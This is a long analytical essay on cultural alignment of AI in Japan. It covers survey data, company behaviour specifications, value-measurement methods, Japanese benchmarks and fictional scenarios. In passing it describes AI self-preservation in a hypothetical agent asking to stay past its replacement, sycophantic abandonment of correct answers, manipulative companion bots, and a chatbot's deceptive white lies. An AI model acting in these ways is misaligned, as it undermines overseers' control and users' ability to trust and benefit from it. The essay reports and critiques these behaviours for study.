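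Karpus and colleagues go too far when they describe exploitation of AI as "absent in Japan". In the Trust game, Japanese players shared less often with the AI than with humans, by ten percentage points. The researchers calculated that, across both games, they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed in Japan. Japanese people may well exploit machines somewhat more than humans. The finding that they exploit machines less than Americans do is much firmer.

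The translation may also have affected the result. The researchers told Americans that the AI was being developed to be "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions". The Japanese version used *ki ni suru*, which can mean to mind or worry about something, and an AI that minds what happens sounds more like someone a player could treat unfairly. The researchers checked key passages by using Google Translate to translate them back into English, which could easily miss this difference.

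It is also unclear why the Japanese players were fairer. They might have believed that the AI had feelings, cared about their reputation even with a machine, or imagined a person, such as a programmer, who would benefit from the AI's points. If they shared for that person's sake, their fairness is no evidence that they saw the AI as a partner.

LMU, the lead author's university, contrasted Japan with "the West" in a press release, although all the Western players in this comparison were American. The release also quoted Karpus's conjecture that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. The games differ from that situation because nobody benefited from the AI's points, whereas a driver who cuts in front of a driverless taxi may delay its passenger.

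### Differences within Japan

National averages hide large differences between age groups. In the Pew poll, 77% of Japanese adults under 35 had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over. That 38-point gap is far larger than the six-point gap between Japan and the United States on the same question. Use varies by age in the same way. In the communications ministry's survey, the gap in use between Japan's older teenagers and its adults was more than twice as wide as the gap between Japan and the United States.

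Japanese attitudes also vary widely. Scores on Bartneck's measure of interacting with robots ran from one end of the scale to the other, with a standard deviation of 0.74, nearly three times the gap between the Japanese and American averages. If you knew only that someone was Japanese, you could say very little about whether they would like talking to a robot.

Involvement with robots often predicts attitudes towards them better than nationality does. The test statistics that Bartneck and colleagues published imply that belonging to an Aibo community explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to robots' social influence and 9% in attitudes to robots and emotions. Nationality, with all seven countries included, explained about 4% and 3%. Nationality explained more of the variation in attitudes to interacting with robots (14% against 7%), but much of that is probably due to the 21 Mexican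 participants, who were very negative. Many of the Aibo community members presumably liked robots before they joined, so membership may not have changed their attitudes.

In MacDorman's weapons test, older and younger academics across both countries differed more from each other than Japanese and American men did.

Sex seems to matter less. In Bartneck's survey, women were somewhat more positive than men about robots' influence on society, but the sexes did not differ significantly under the other two headings. Karpus and colleagues found no systematic differences in cooperation by sex, age or religiosity. The religiosity result is slight evidence against religious explanations of Japanese attitudes, but self-reported religiosity may be a poor measure in a country where many people visit shrines without calling themselves religious.

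### How much of the partner claim survives

Moderate evidence suggests that adults in Japan are more open than Americans to conversation with chatbots, and that in 2021 they were less willing to cheat an AI for a small sum. Karpus and colleagues note that other researchers have found people exploiting machines in Britain too, so the contrast may extend beyond the United States. There is no good evidence that Japanese people in general love robots, or that they are more enthusiastic about AI than Germans are.

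Even the games don't show that Japanese people treat AI as a full partner. People can deal honestly with someone without wanting their company. Karpus and colleagues observed a single choice in a game with a stranger, whereas a partnership lasts and survives disagreements. Japanese people can also be more open to machines than Americans are and still see AI mainly as a tool, which is how Japanese respondents described it when the communications ministry asked them.

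None of these researchers asked how a chatbot should behave. The lonely man in Osaka might share his winnings with an AI and still want it to remind him that it is software. To find out what users like him prefer, a developer could give Japanese and American users a chatbot for several weeks, with half of each group getting a version that accepts being called a friend. It could then ask them which version they wanted to keep and whether they had spent more or less time with other people.

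## Cultural alignment: how local norms enter a model and how the result is measured

A developer that knew which kind of chatbot Japanese users wanted to keep would still have to train a model to behave that way and check that the training had worked. Researchers call this goal cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's knowledge, manners and expressed values match those of a given population. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

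### Four layers in one reply

It helps to divide cultural alignment into four layers:

| Layer | What it covers | How someone could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge | Customs, laws, institutions and history | Compare the answer with reference works |
| Language and politeness | Grammar, honorifics, and what people leave unsaid | Ask fluent speakers |
| Expressed values | How the model weighs things like duty, family and freedom when it gives advice | Compare it with surveys, though people in one country disagree |
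| Conception of AI's role | Whether the model acts as a tool, an assistant, a partner or a companion | Ask people how they want it to act, which few researchers have done |

Suppose the lonely man in Osaka writes to his chatbot in Japanese. His manager's mother has died and the wake is tonight, but he has promised to have dinner with his sister. He asks how much money to take, what to say to the family and whether to go. He adds that the chatbot is the only friend he can ask.

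The question about money tests whether a model knows Japanese mourning customs, and a model that recommends flowers and a card fails it. People going to a wake in Japan usually bring condolence money in a special envelope. By custom they avoid crisp new banknotes, which could suggest that they had been expecting the death.

A model could know all this and still write him an inappropriate condolence message. Formal condolences avoid words such as *kasanegasane* ("repeatedly") because repetition hints at another death. The casual grammar he uses with the bot would be just as inappropriate.

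Whether he should go to the wake is a question of values. The model might answer that family comes first and his employer has no claim on his evening, or that he must go. Many people in Japan would agree with each answer, so neither is simply the Japanese one. A better answer might be that he can pay his respects briefly and have a late dinner with his sister.

When he mentions friendship, the model can say that it is glad to be his friend, remind him that it is software, or ignore the remark and continue with the envelope. Each reply implies a position on AI's role, and we can't determine from the model's grasp of etiquette which position suits Japan.

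Failures on the last two layers are easy to miss when the model writes good Japanese. Advice with perfect honorifics will sound Japanese even if the model learned it from American self-help books.

### Where local norms get in

Pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge and language. Developers have far less Japanese text than English, but it includes many etiquette guides, so a large model will probably get the envelope right. It also includes advice columns, novels and comics, which contain a wide range of opinions about employers and sisters. Post-training largely determines which of these opinions the model expresses by default.

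A company can produce written examples in Japanese cheaply by translating its English ones, but the translations will keep some English manners. For instance, an English reply might address the user as "you" in every sentence. The usual Japanese translation, *anata*, sounds cold or presumptuous in many polite conversations, where speakers would use the person's name or leave the pronoun out. A Japanese writer working from scratch would avoid this without thinking, and might also choose different situations to write about.

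Preference ratings can affect the values and role layers a good deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of Japanese raters and 30% of American raters prefer a reply that accepts being called a friend. If 95% of the raters are American and the rest are Japanese, only 32% of the whole group prefers that reply. By the usual formula, the program that scores answers will learn to score it about 0.75 points below the alternative. If all the raters were Japanese, the program would learn to score it about 0.85 points above the alternative.

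The scoring program can learn that preferences differ between languages, but only if it is trained on enough Japanese conversations rated by Japanese people. Otherwise it will mostly apply what it learned from English. Hiring raters in Japan may not be enough either, because companies usually give raters instructions. If those instructions were written in San Francisco, a rater in Nagoya who follows them contributes fluent Japanese but applies the values of the people who wrote them.

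That rulebook is often based on a behaviour specification, which can cover every layer but is most useful for values and role, where there is no reference work to consult. A person or a model still has to interpret the specification. If a company writes "be respectful" and has another model grade the answers, the training will reflect how the grading model interprets "respectful".

The easiest way to give a model local norms is through the system prompt, the instructions that a business places before the conversation. A companion-app maker in Osaka could write "speak politely, never call yourself a friend, and encourage the user to see other people" in five minutes. It could also paste in a guide to funerals. But a model that has learned little about Japan may follow such instructions clumsily.

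### OpenAI's rules on defaults and local norms

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish behaviour specifications, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. The paper identifies eight open problems in writing these specifications.

OpenAI's Model Spec matters most for Japan because ChatGPT seems to be the most popular chatbot there. The current version, the eighth, dates from 29 October 2026. Each principle in it has one of five levels of authority, as described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026):

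| Level | What can change the principle |
| --- | --- |
| Root | Nothing anyone writes in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, for example according to the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user |
| Guideline | The context, even if nobody asks |

OpenAI wants to keep as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to give users the most freedom and avoid being overprotective. Cultural defaults fit naturally at that level. If the Osaka man writes in polite Japanese, the model can reply in polite Japanese without being told to.

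According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added a default of following relevant social norms. This default works well for the wake because the norms for envelopes are well known. It helps much less with the remark about friendship, because Japan has no settled norm about calling a chatbot a friend, and a model told to follow one would have to guess.

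OpenAI also deleted most of its detailed rules on style. In sections of the August version, it told the model to be warm and to love humanity. In the new version, OpenAI deliberately leaves style, personality and many details of interaction open so that users' preferences can determine them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

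For users in Japan, deleting the worldwide instruction to be warm leaves more room for local manners, because the instruction could easily produce behaviour that seems pushy in Japanese. But a chatbot needs some manner before its user expresses a preference, and that manner now depends more on training examples and ratings, which outsiders can't read, and less on a published rule that they could criticise.

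Some of the new instructions do concern AI's role. OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", which Constantin also noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The company asks GPT to encourage people's ties with those around them, as far as this fits their own goals, and not to replace human relationships. It also warns against answering a request for help with an unwanted lecture, according to 日本時事新聞. So GPT should probably help the man with the wake and take the dinner with his sister seriously, without lecturing him about loneliness. OpenAI could accept either a chatbot that lets him call it a friend or one that gently declines, as long as it doesn't take his sister's place.

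OpenAI is stricter about facts and opinions. According to Newsroom America, a user can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems likely to prefer it. Under this rule, the model should not take the Japanese government's view of islands that Japan and a neighbour both claim just because the question is in Japanese.

All of this describes OpenAI's aims. The company states that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a good rule about social norms is weak evidence that ChatGPT observes those norms in Japan.

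### Localisation and its limits

In February 2026, OpenAI published a separate policy on adapting its models to particular countries, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. It promised models that speak with local accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. OpenAI said that governments keep asking for AI that they can build with the company and that goes beyond translation. Its first pilot was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

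Under the policy, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added. The bans on helping with mass surveillance, persecution and weapons of mass destruction apply in every country.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines the boundary more exactly by stating that localisation in OpenAI's own consumer products should never override a principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz found the section containing such commitments unchanged in the latest revision, so this clause very probably still applies.

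This gives individual users in Japan more control over user-level principles than a national localisation programme would have. A user can explicitly set one aside, but a Japanese edition of ChatGPT can't do so for everyone in the country.

The exception for legal compliance also favours countries that pass binding laws. Japan mostly issues guidelines, and following a voluntary guideline presumably doesn't count as legal compliance. To change a default above the Spec's guideline level, the Japanese government would have to legislate or persuade OpenAI to rewrite the Spec for the whole world. The clause covers only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so a Japanese business that builds its own app on OpenAI's models has more freedom and can change anything at the developer level or below.

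It is unclear whether a localised ChatGPT could accept being called a friend more readily. OpenAI might treat this as a matter of tone, which localisation can change. But if OpenAI treated it as replacing human relationships, the answer would depend on the level of the principle against doing so.

### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. He thinks OpenAI's latest Model Spec has, if anything, increased the difference.

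The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers cultural difference mainly under the heading of pluralism. Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, help people on their own terms, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. On contested political questions, Claude should by default offer balanced information and use neutral words.

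A business can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and a user can adjust them within what the business allows. Seven hard constraints, including one against helping to create biological weapons, apply whatever anyone says. A business also can't remove certain protections for users, such as the rule that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

Anthropic leaves much to Claude's judgement when an instruction about language is ambiguous. In one of its examples, a business has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and forgotten that some users don't speak English, or it may have wanted English regardless. If the context doesn't settle it, Claude might reply formally in both English and French.

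Anthropic wants Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This is quite close to OpenAI's instruction, though the two companies start from different theories.

Anthropic's constitution sets no country-by-country defaults. A model with good judgement could adapt better to a Japanese user than one following a list of rules, since nobody can write a rule for every social occasion. But judgement is harder for outsiders to check than compliance with rules. If Claude treated Japanese users too familiarly, they would struggle to point to a sentence in the constitution that it had broken, and Anthropic's own staff might not notice.

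### A thousand people rank the answers

OpenAI has also asked members of the public what they think. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries, including Japan. About a third lived in the United States. It worked like this:

1. Researchers chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They prepared four answers to each, three of them written to reflect different opinions and one from the model GPT-4o.
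2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer.
3. A reasoning model read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers according to it.
4. Where the two rankings differed, a researcher or another model proposed changes to the Spec.
5. OpenAI's staff decided internally which changes to adopt.

People agreed with the model's reading of the Spec about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly about what a model may say, particularly on politics, sexual or graphic material, and conspiracy theories.

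OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed some and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. Some changes only clarified the wording, while others altered a principle. The higher a principle's level of authority, the less likely OpenAI was to change it in response to the public. The researchers found that people still did part of the work better than the automated method. In one conversation, a researcher realised that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the method missed.

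This was a serious attempt to consult people outside the company, but we can learn very little about Japan from it. If a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 37 each on average. With 37 people, an estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. If agreement among 37 participants from one country fell from 80% to 50%, the overall figure would drop by only about one point.

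Participants also had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. In Japan, that excludes many people, including most elderly users, whose views on politeness would be especially useful. Participants judged each exchange in isolation, which is a poor way to learn what they think of a chatbot they might talk to every night for a year.

OpenAI acknowledged most of these problems. It also said that some disagreements reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggested that future work could define several defaults for different value systems. Its localisation policy, published about five months later, allows much less than this suggestion.

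### How to turn values into a distance

OpenAI compared people's rankings of a set of answers with a ranking of the same answers based on a document. Academic researchers more often give a model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, and measure how far the model's answers are from each country's average.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three questions have answers from 1 to 10:

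| Question | Japan | United States | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How important is religion in your life? | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| How important is it to make your own choices? | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| How important is it to avoid bothering others? | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The model's distance from Japan is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between its answers and the Japanese averages. The differences are 1, 3 and 0, so the distance is √10, or about 3.2. For the United States they are 2, 2 and 1, so the distance is √9, or 3, which makes the model slightly closer to the United States.

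Now suppose that the researcher rewords the second question and the model answers 7 instead of 8. Its distance becomes about 2.2 from Japan and 2.4 from the United States. The model now scores closer to Japan, although nobody has retrained it.

Comparing a model's answers with a country's average can also mislead. If half the country answers 1 and the other half answers 9, a model that answers 5 will match the average exactly, even though nobody there gave that answer. Response styles can distort the comparison too. If people in Japan often choose the middle option out of caution, a model that avoids taking sides will score close to Japanese respondents regardless of what it says in real conversations.

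The best-known study of this kind is *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), by Tao, Viberg and colleagues. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from international values surveys and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

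Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer like an average person from a particular country. With the three newer models, this brought the answers closer to those of real people for 71–81% of the countries and territories. That is a large effect for one added sentence, but it didn't help for the remaining fifth or more. It is also strange to ask a model to imitate an average citizen when the user wants advice about his own life. The Osaka man is asking about an evening when his sister is waiting at a restaurant, and an average of 120 million people leaves out circumstances like that.

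OpenAI replaced all five models long ago, so the results are not good evidence about the chatbots people in Japan use now.

### Why the distances may mean little

The doubts about the method are more lasting. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested three assumptions behind most studies of this kind:

- **Stability:** the result reflects the model and would survive a change in how researchers present the questions.
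- **Extrapolability:** a model that matches a country on some issues will match it on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

Leading models' apparent preferences changed a great deal with the format of the questions. How well a model matched a culture on one set of issues poorly predicted how well it matched on issues the researchers had held back. Models also behaved erratically when prompted to take a cultural perspective. Khan and colleagues showed that a narrow experiment with selectively chosen evidence can give a misleading picture of a model's cultural leanings.

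In the invented example, the change from 8 to 7 is the first kind of failure. The second would matter more to a Japanese developer. If its model gives typical Japanese answers about religion and the family, the developer might conclude, without testing this, that the model will also treat elderly users as Japanese people expect.

This shows that a questionnaire given once, in one format, is an unreliable way to detect a model's cultural leanings, not that models have none. If a company trains a model on mostly English text and has mostly American raters judge it, the model will pick up some leanings from them. Newer models may be more consistent, but a researcher who thinks so should show it by repeating the checks.

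Researchers could modestly improve the measurement by asking every question in both Japanese and English, in, say, 20 wordings with the answer options in different orders, and reporting the spread. If rewording a question shifts a model's answers by more than the gap between the Japanese and American averages, researchers can't tell which country the model resembles.

Even a perfectly stable result would be incomplete. A questionnaire tests expressed values but does not measure the use of honorifics, which needs human evaluators, as in the joint multilingual tests that J-AISI took part in. The standard values surveys also predate chatbots, so they contain no national average for how an AI should respond to being called a friend, and researchers have no baseline to compare a model's answer with.

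### What Japanese datasets and models can reach

Japanese researchers have mostly worked on problems with clearer answers. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata et al., 2025) describes a dataset of the same name, with 1,800 questions that need care and a reference answer for each. The questions were written by hand to reflect how people in Japan use language models, so they avoid the awkwardness of translated American prompts.

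When the team trained a Japanese model on AnswerCarefully, its answers became safer without becoming less useful in general. This is encouraging because 1,800 examples is very few for post-training, and a university could afford to write them. The team also used the dataset as a benchmark to compare 12 Japanese models, but it cannot show whether a model would do equally well over a month of conversation with a lonely user. AnswerCarefully may be the dataset that J-AISI supplied to other countries, since it came from a project based at the National Institute of Informatics.

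The questions are Japanese, but the risk categories come from earlier English-language datasets. One of those, Do-Not-Answer, has a category for users who treat a chatbot as a human. Including that category assumes that this behaviour is a risk, which is a view about AI's role. A Japanese team that borrowed it could write every example in Osaka dialect and still teach a model the view of the people who drew up the list. That view may be right, but the team would have adopted it along with the categories, without anyone in Japan debating it.

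JBBQ tests for social bias. Yanaka, Han and colleagues adapted it from an American benchmark in *Analyzing Social Biases in Japanese Large Language Models* (2024). It has about 50,000 questions on age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance and sexual orientation. A typical item describes two people, one old and one young, and asks which is bad with computers. If the description doesn't include that information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old person has relied on a stereotype.

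Larger open Japanese models answered more JBBQ questions correctly, but their bias scores also rose, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be fairer. Warning the models about bias or having them reason step by step reduced the effect. JBBQ tests only one part of the values layer, and within that part it omits nationality and ethnicity, so it wouldn't detect prejudice against Japan's Korean residents.

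Domestic models mainly improve the first two layers. A company that pre-trains its own model can include more Japanese text. Others continue pre-training a foreign model, as the Swallow project in Tokyo did with Meta's Llama 2, which then got much better at answering questions in Japanese. More text about Japan should help a model with the envelope and the condolence, but it will do less for the remark about friendship. If a Japanese company generates its training examples with an American model to save money, its own model will also pick up the American model's manner.

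In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office promised to promote both the development and the evaluation of AI "based on Japan's culture and customs". The same item calls for more high-quality Japanese-language data, including data that already exists. The Cabinet Office also wants GENAI, the government's in-house AI system, to actively use models developed in Japan. It plans to work with other countries on models that reflect diverse languages and cultures, which suggests that it doesn't see cultural alignment as a concern only for Japan.

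The plan doesn't define "culture and customs", and the specific measures under that heading concern data. They should help with knowledge and language, for which developers mostly need more and better text. They may affect values a little. But Japanese texts portray machines as friends like Doraemon, as rebellious robots and as ordinary tools, so a developer with more of these texts would still have to decide which portrayal a chatbot should resemble.

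Somebody would have to write the answer down for that to happen. OpenAI has waived its copyright in the Model Spec, as 日本時事新聞 noted, so a Japanese developer could copy it, rewrite the passages on relationships and politeness, and train a model on the result. J-AISI could do something similar with the AI-readable guidelines it may write. Deciding what the new passages should say would take much longer than copying the document, and most of the surveys needed to write them well don't exist yet.

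## Four behaviours on which national norms may differ

Without those surveys, a developer adapting a model to Japan could start from specific conversations. The four below are fictional, and each involves a behaviour that people in different countries might judge differently. The replies described as current defaults are based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's published aims, so a real model might answer differently.

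### A chatbot that says "welcome back"

A man in Osaka has named his chatbot Haru. At eleven each night he types *tadaima* ("I'm home"), and tonight he adds that almost nobody spoke to him at work. The usual answer to *tadaima* is *okaeri* ("welcome back"), which someone already at home says to the person coming in. Haru's reply would sound cold without *okaeri*, but saying it means playing the part of someone who lives with him.

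A current model would probably say *okaeri*, because he set up the persona and the greeting does no obvious harm. It would then ask about his day and perhaps whether he has talked to his sister this week.

The writing on robots as partners suggests that a Japanese default should be warmer than this, but the best comparative figures suggest the opposite. The communications ministry also asked people in the United States, Germany and China whether generative AI was a tool, a friend or something else to them:

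| Answer | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine or tool | 38.3% | 46.0% | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| Friend | 10.9% | 25.3% | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| Family member | 6.2% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 22.1% |
| Counsellor | 12.9% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Colleague | 4.0% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 20.7% |

Japanese respondents were the least likely to choose "friend", "family member" or "colleague". They were also the least likely to feel close to AI or emotionally supported by it. The ministry thinks this may change as more people in Japan use AI. But lower AI use in Japan doesn't explain the whole gap with the United States. Even if everyone who chose "friend" had used AI, they would make up about 19% of Japanese users and 33% of American ones.

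The American figure may not be reliable, however. The ministry surveyed only 624 people in each foreign country, according to 客観日本's *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026). The wording of the question also seems to matter a great deal. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes another American survey, in which 27% of adult internet users had social or emotional interactions with AI and a third of those considered it a friend. That is about 9% of adult internet users, close to the Japanese figure.

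Results within Japan vary just as much. Only 2.8% of Japanese respondents told the ministry that AI was a lover to them. But in a survey of 8,200 people aged 20 to 59 by the sociologist Masahiro Yamada, about one in six of those who used AI for personal purposes had at times thought they were in love with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *My Ideal Type Who Says What I Want to Hear*.

The advertising company Dentsu surveyed 3,000 people in May 2026. Onoe reports in *Do People Prefer Talking to AI Over Other People!?* that 33.9% often consulted AI and that 43.6% of those would rather talk to AI than to people, which is about 15% of the sample. The people in this 15% were more eager than average to meet people and share experiences with friends. Onoe suggests that they like company but find it tiring to keep reading other people's moods.

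Officials worry about dependence even though few people call AI a friend. The communications ministry lists dependence through excessive use among AI's risks in *令和8年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026), the foreword to its white paper. In June, the Consumer Commission's secretariat told its expert panel that conversational AI can produce psychological dependence similar to dependence on a person. In November, according to 日本時事新聞, the secretariat presented a draft outline of the panel's report, which stresses preventive measures that don't rely on consumers noticing the harm. Ryall (2026) reports in *Japan confronts the dark side of its teenagers’ AI addiction* that an assault case involving five girls also drew attention to the misuse of AI, though one case is weak evidence of how common such problems are.

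It is hard to say whether the man in Osaka is dependent. In *対話型AIに対する依存*, a presentation to the same panel, Tatsuya Nomura (2026) defined dependence as a once-useful habit that now does harm and that the person can't control. By that definition, talking to Haru every night would not make the man dependent, but cancelling dinners with his sister to do so might. Nomura also distinguished between relying on AI as a tool and relying on it as a conveniently agreeable companion. An AI that flatters people can help them maintain a view of themselves that someone ought to correct.

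According to Nomura, existing questionnaires mostly measure the first kind of reliance and may miss cultural differences such as *amae* (roughly, presuming on another person's indulgence). Nomura therefore wants a Japanese scale. Until researchers have one, there will be only limited evidence on whether Japanese users are more or less prone to dependence than others.

Interviews with users of AI companions suggest what to avoid. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions claimed to need them and pressed them to keep talking. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. Another told a user that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that treating the AI as a genuine companion coincided with relational harm 27 times, more than any other form of emotional overreliance. That count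 may be high because the belief is common, and it doesn't show that the belief caused the harm.

A locally adjusted default could be warm without being needy. *Mikasa* (2026) bases the design of an AI companion on *oshi* culture, in which fans support a favourite performer or character for years. This bond involves steady encouragement, emotional distance and no exclusivity. Haru might reply, "*Okaeri*. You got through it, and I'm cheering for you. Your sister would enjoy the stapler story." This is only a design idea, and some fans become obsessive, but it is more specific than "be a partner".

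Another local example is a counselling chatbot in Hachioji, in western Tokyo. In a three-month pilot, people used it 1,243 times for an average of 63 minutes, according to The Japan Times. It ends conversations by recommending a welfare consultation service. About 19% of users came back for another session, so most did not form a nightly habit. However, cities are introducing such chatbots because they lack trained staff, so staff at the recommended service may be hard to reach.

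A colder default would hurt isolated people the most. Ryoko Fukuzawa's *悩みごとの相談相手は、人間よりAI？* reports that about half of unmarried men in Japan have nobody to talk to about their worries. A warmer default might keep the man in Osaka company without improving his life. Yamashita's *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* (2026) describes a British study of about 6,000 people in which roughly 80% followed the AI's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve.

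### "That would be a little difficult"

A guest at a small inn in Kanazawa asks the inn's chatbot whether she can keep her room until three on Sunday. She can't, because the next guests arrive at two.

| Possible reply | What she will probably believe |
| --- | --- |
| "No. Check-out is at eleven." | She has to leave, which is true |
| "The next guests arrive at two, so three would be a little difficult. We can look after your luggage." | She has to leave, which is true |
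| "I'll ask the manager and do my best." (Nobody asks the manager.) | She still has a chance, which is false |
| "We have repairs booked in that room." (There are no repairs.) | She has to leave, but for a false reason |

The second reply is indirect but honest, because a Japanese reader will recognise the refusal and the reason is true. The last two are polite untruths, and the third could do real harm if she books a later train.

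Whether an indirect refusal is clear also depends on the reader. In Japanese business letters, *kentō shimasu* ("we will consider it") is often a courteous refusal, and an experienced buyer will take it as one. A tourist reading it through a translation app may keep waiting for an answer. Since the chatbot often can't tell who is reading, it should state the fact that makes the request impossible, as in the second reply.

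Anthropic's constitution rules out both white lies and technically true statements meant to create a false impression. Claude could therefore give either of the first two replies but neither of the others. The second reply could be the Japanese default without any change to this rule.

The evidence of a national difference here is thin. People refuse each other's requests with "a little difficult", but that doesn't show what they want from a chatbot. Dentsu reports that about 70% of 200 Japanese students were moderately or very careful about their choice of words, but it gives no figures for students elsewhere. People who choose their words carefully may not want to be lied to. They may also forgive an innkeeper who tells a white lie out of embarrassment, but resent the same lie from software because it has no embarrassment to hide.

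Some tests could push models towards bluntness. *PARROT* (2025) describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark that uses 10,404 queries to measure whether models protect a user's "face", or social standing. It counts indirectness as a form of social sycophancy, alongside behaviours such as excessive validation. Training a model to do well on ELEPHANT could remove replies like the inn's second one along with the flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive the answers. Researchers would have to ask Japanese readers whether soft answers seem evasive to them.

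Being direct might lose the inn some goodwill, but being indirect could do much more harm in an emergency. If a man tells a clinic's chatbot that he has crushing chest pain, it should tell him to call an ambulance now, in words that nobody could mistake for a suggestion.

### The department head's delivery plan

A department head at a delivery company in Sendai asks the firm's AI assistant to polish a slide for Thursday's board meeting. The slide sets a target of 90 deliveries a day with 12 vans but says each van can make six a day. "The president already likes the idea," the department head writes, "so please just fix the wording."

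Twelve vans making six deliveries each complete 72 deliveries, 18 fewer than the slide claims. A current model should fix the wording and point out the discrepancy, because both OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to avoid flattery. An assistant adapted to Japan could make the same point as a question: "I may have missed something, but I get 72 from these figures. Will a contractor handle the other 18?" This lets the department head correct the slide without admitting a mistake.

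Timing matters too, because Japanese companies often practise *nemawashi*, sounding people out privately before a formal meeting. In a shared chat, the assistant could send the objection to the department head alone. But if it kept quiet out of respect for rank, the company would promise 18 deliveries a day that it couldn't make.

One might expect models to be more deferential in Japanese. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tested three models in six languages, with 100 questions per language from each of two datasets. First the model answered a factual multiple-choice question. Then the user objected, for example by saying that most people disagreed. These are the shares of correct answers that the models abandoned:

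| Model | Common misconceptions, English | Common misconceptions, Japanese | General knowledge, English | General knowledge, Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 47% | 68% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 10% | 63% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 23% | 25% | 30% |

Qwen gave way far less often in Japanese than in English, although it knew fewer of the answers in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini behaved much the same in both languages. So these models were not generally more deferential in Japanese. But they are small models, and a fact in a quiz is easier to defend than a criticism of someone's plan.

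Across all six languages, GPT-5.4 mini abandoned correct answers most often when the user flatly said the answer was wrong and told it to reconsider. It did so for 39% of its correct answers on one dataset and 48% on the other, compared with 13–18% under gentler kinds of pressure. Pokharel and Agrawal call this "authoritative" pressure, but the term describes the user's tone, and no user claimed to be senior to anyone. The department head might therefore get false agreement just by being curt.

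Prompting the models to reason worked better than telling them to stand firm. The delivery company could therefore tell its assistant to redo the arithmetic before answering an objection.

Changing the training may take more than hiring Japanese raters. Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference ratings, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and in training on example answers, and that ratings are a secondary cause. If so, a developer should pay particular attention to its Japanese examples, including ones in which a junior employee politely corrects a superior.

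None of this shows how Japanese managers want a model to disagree with them, so the evidence of a national difference is again thin. Dentsu's survey does show why agreement can be risky. Among people who often consulted AI, 47% of those in their forties trusted its opinions over their own intuition, compared with 36% of the whole group. Many department heads are about that age, and one who asked the assistant to check a plan might take a lack of objections as approval.

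A busy person might skim past a message phrased as a question. If the department head ignores the first message, the assistant should say plainly that the two numbers don't match. A direct statement is harder to miss but could embarrass the department head if colleagues see it.

### An AI that says "we"

An AI agent at a parts maker in Hamamatsu takes orders and posts updates in the sales team's chat. On Friday the team leader, Mori, writes, "We're moving to a new system on Monday. Please stop at five and hand over your notes."

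Speaking as a tool, the agent could reply, "Order processing will stop at five. The notes are in the shared folder." Speaking as a member of the team, it might write, "Understood. I'll stop at five. One of our orders is still open, and I've left a note about it. Thank you for working with me." Either reply would be fine, but it would be alarming if the agent wrote, "Could I stay until the end of the month? Everyone here depends on me."

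A current model would probably use a fairly neutral voice and do as Mori asked, since developers want their models to accept correction and shutdown.

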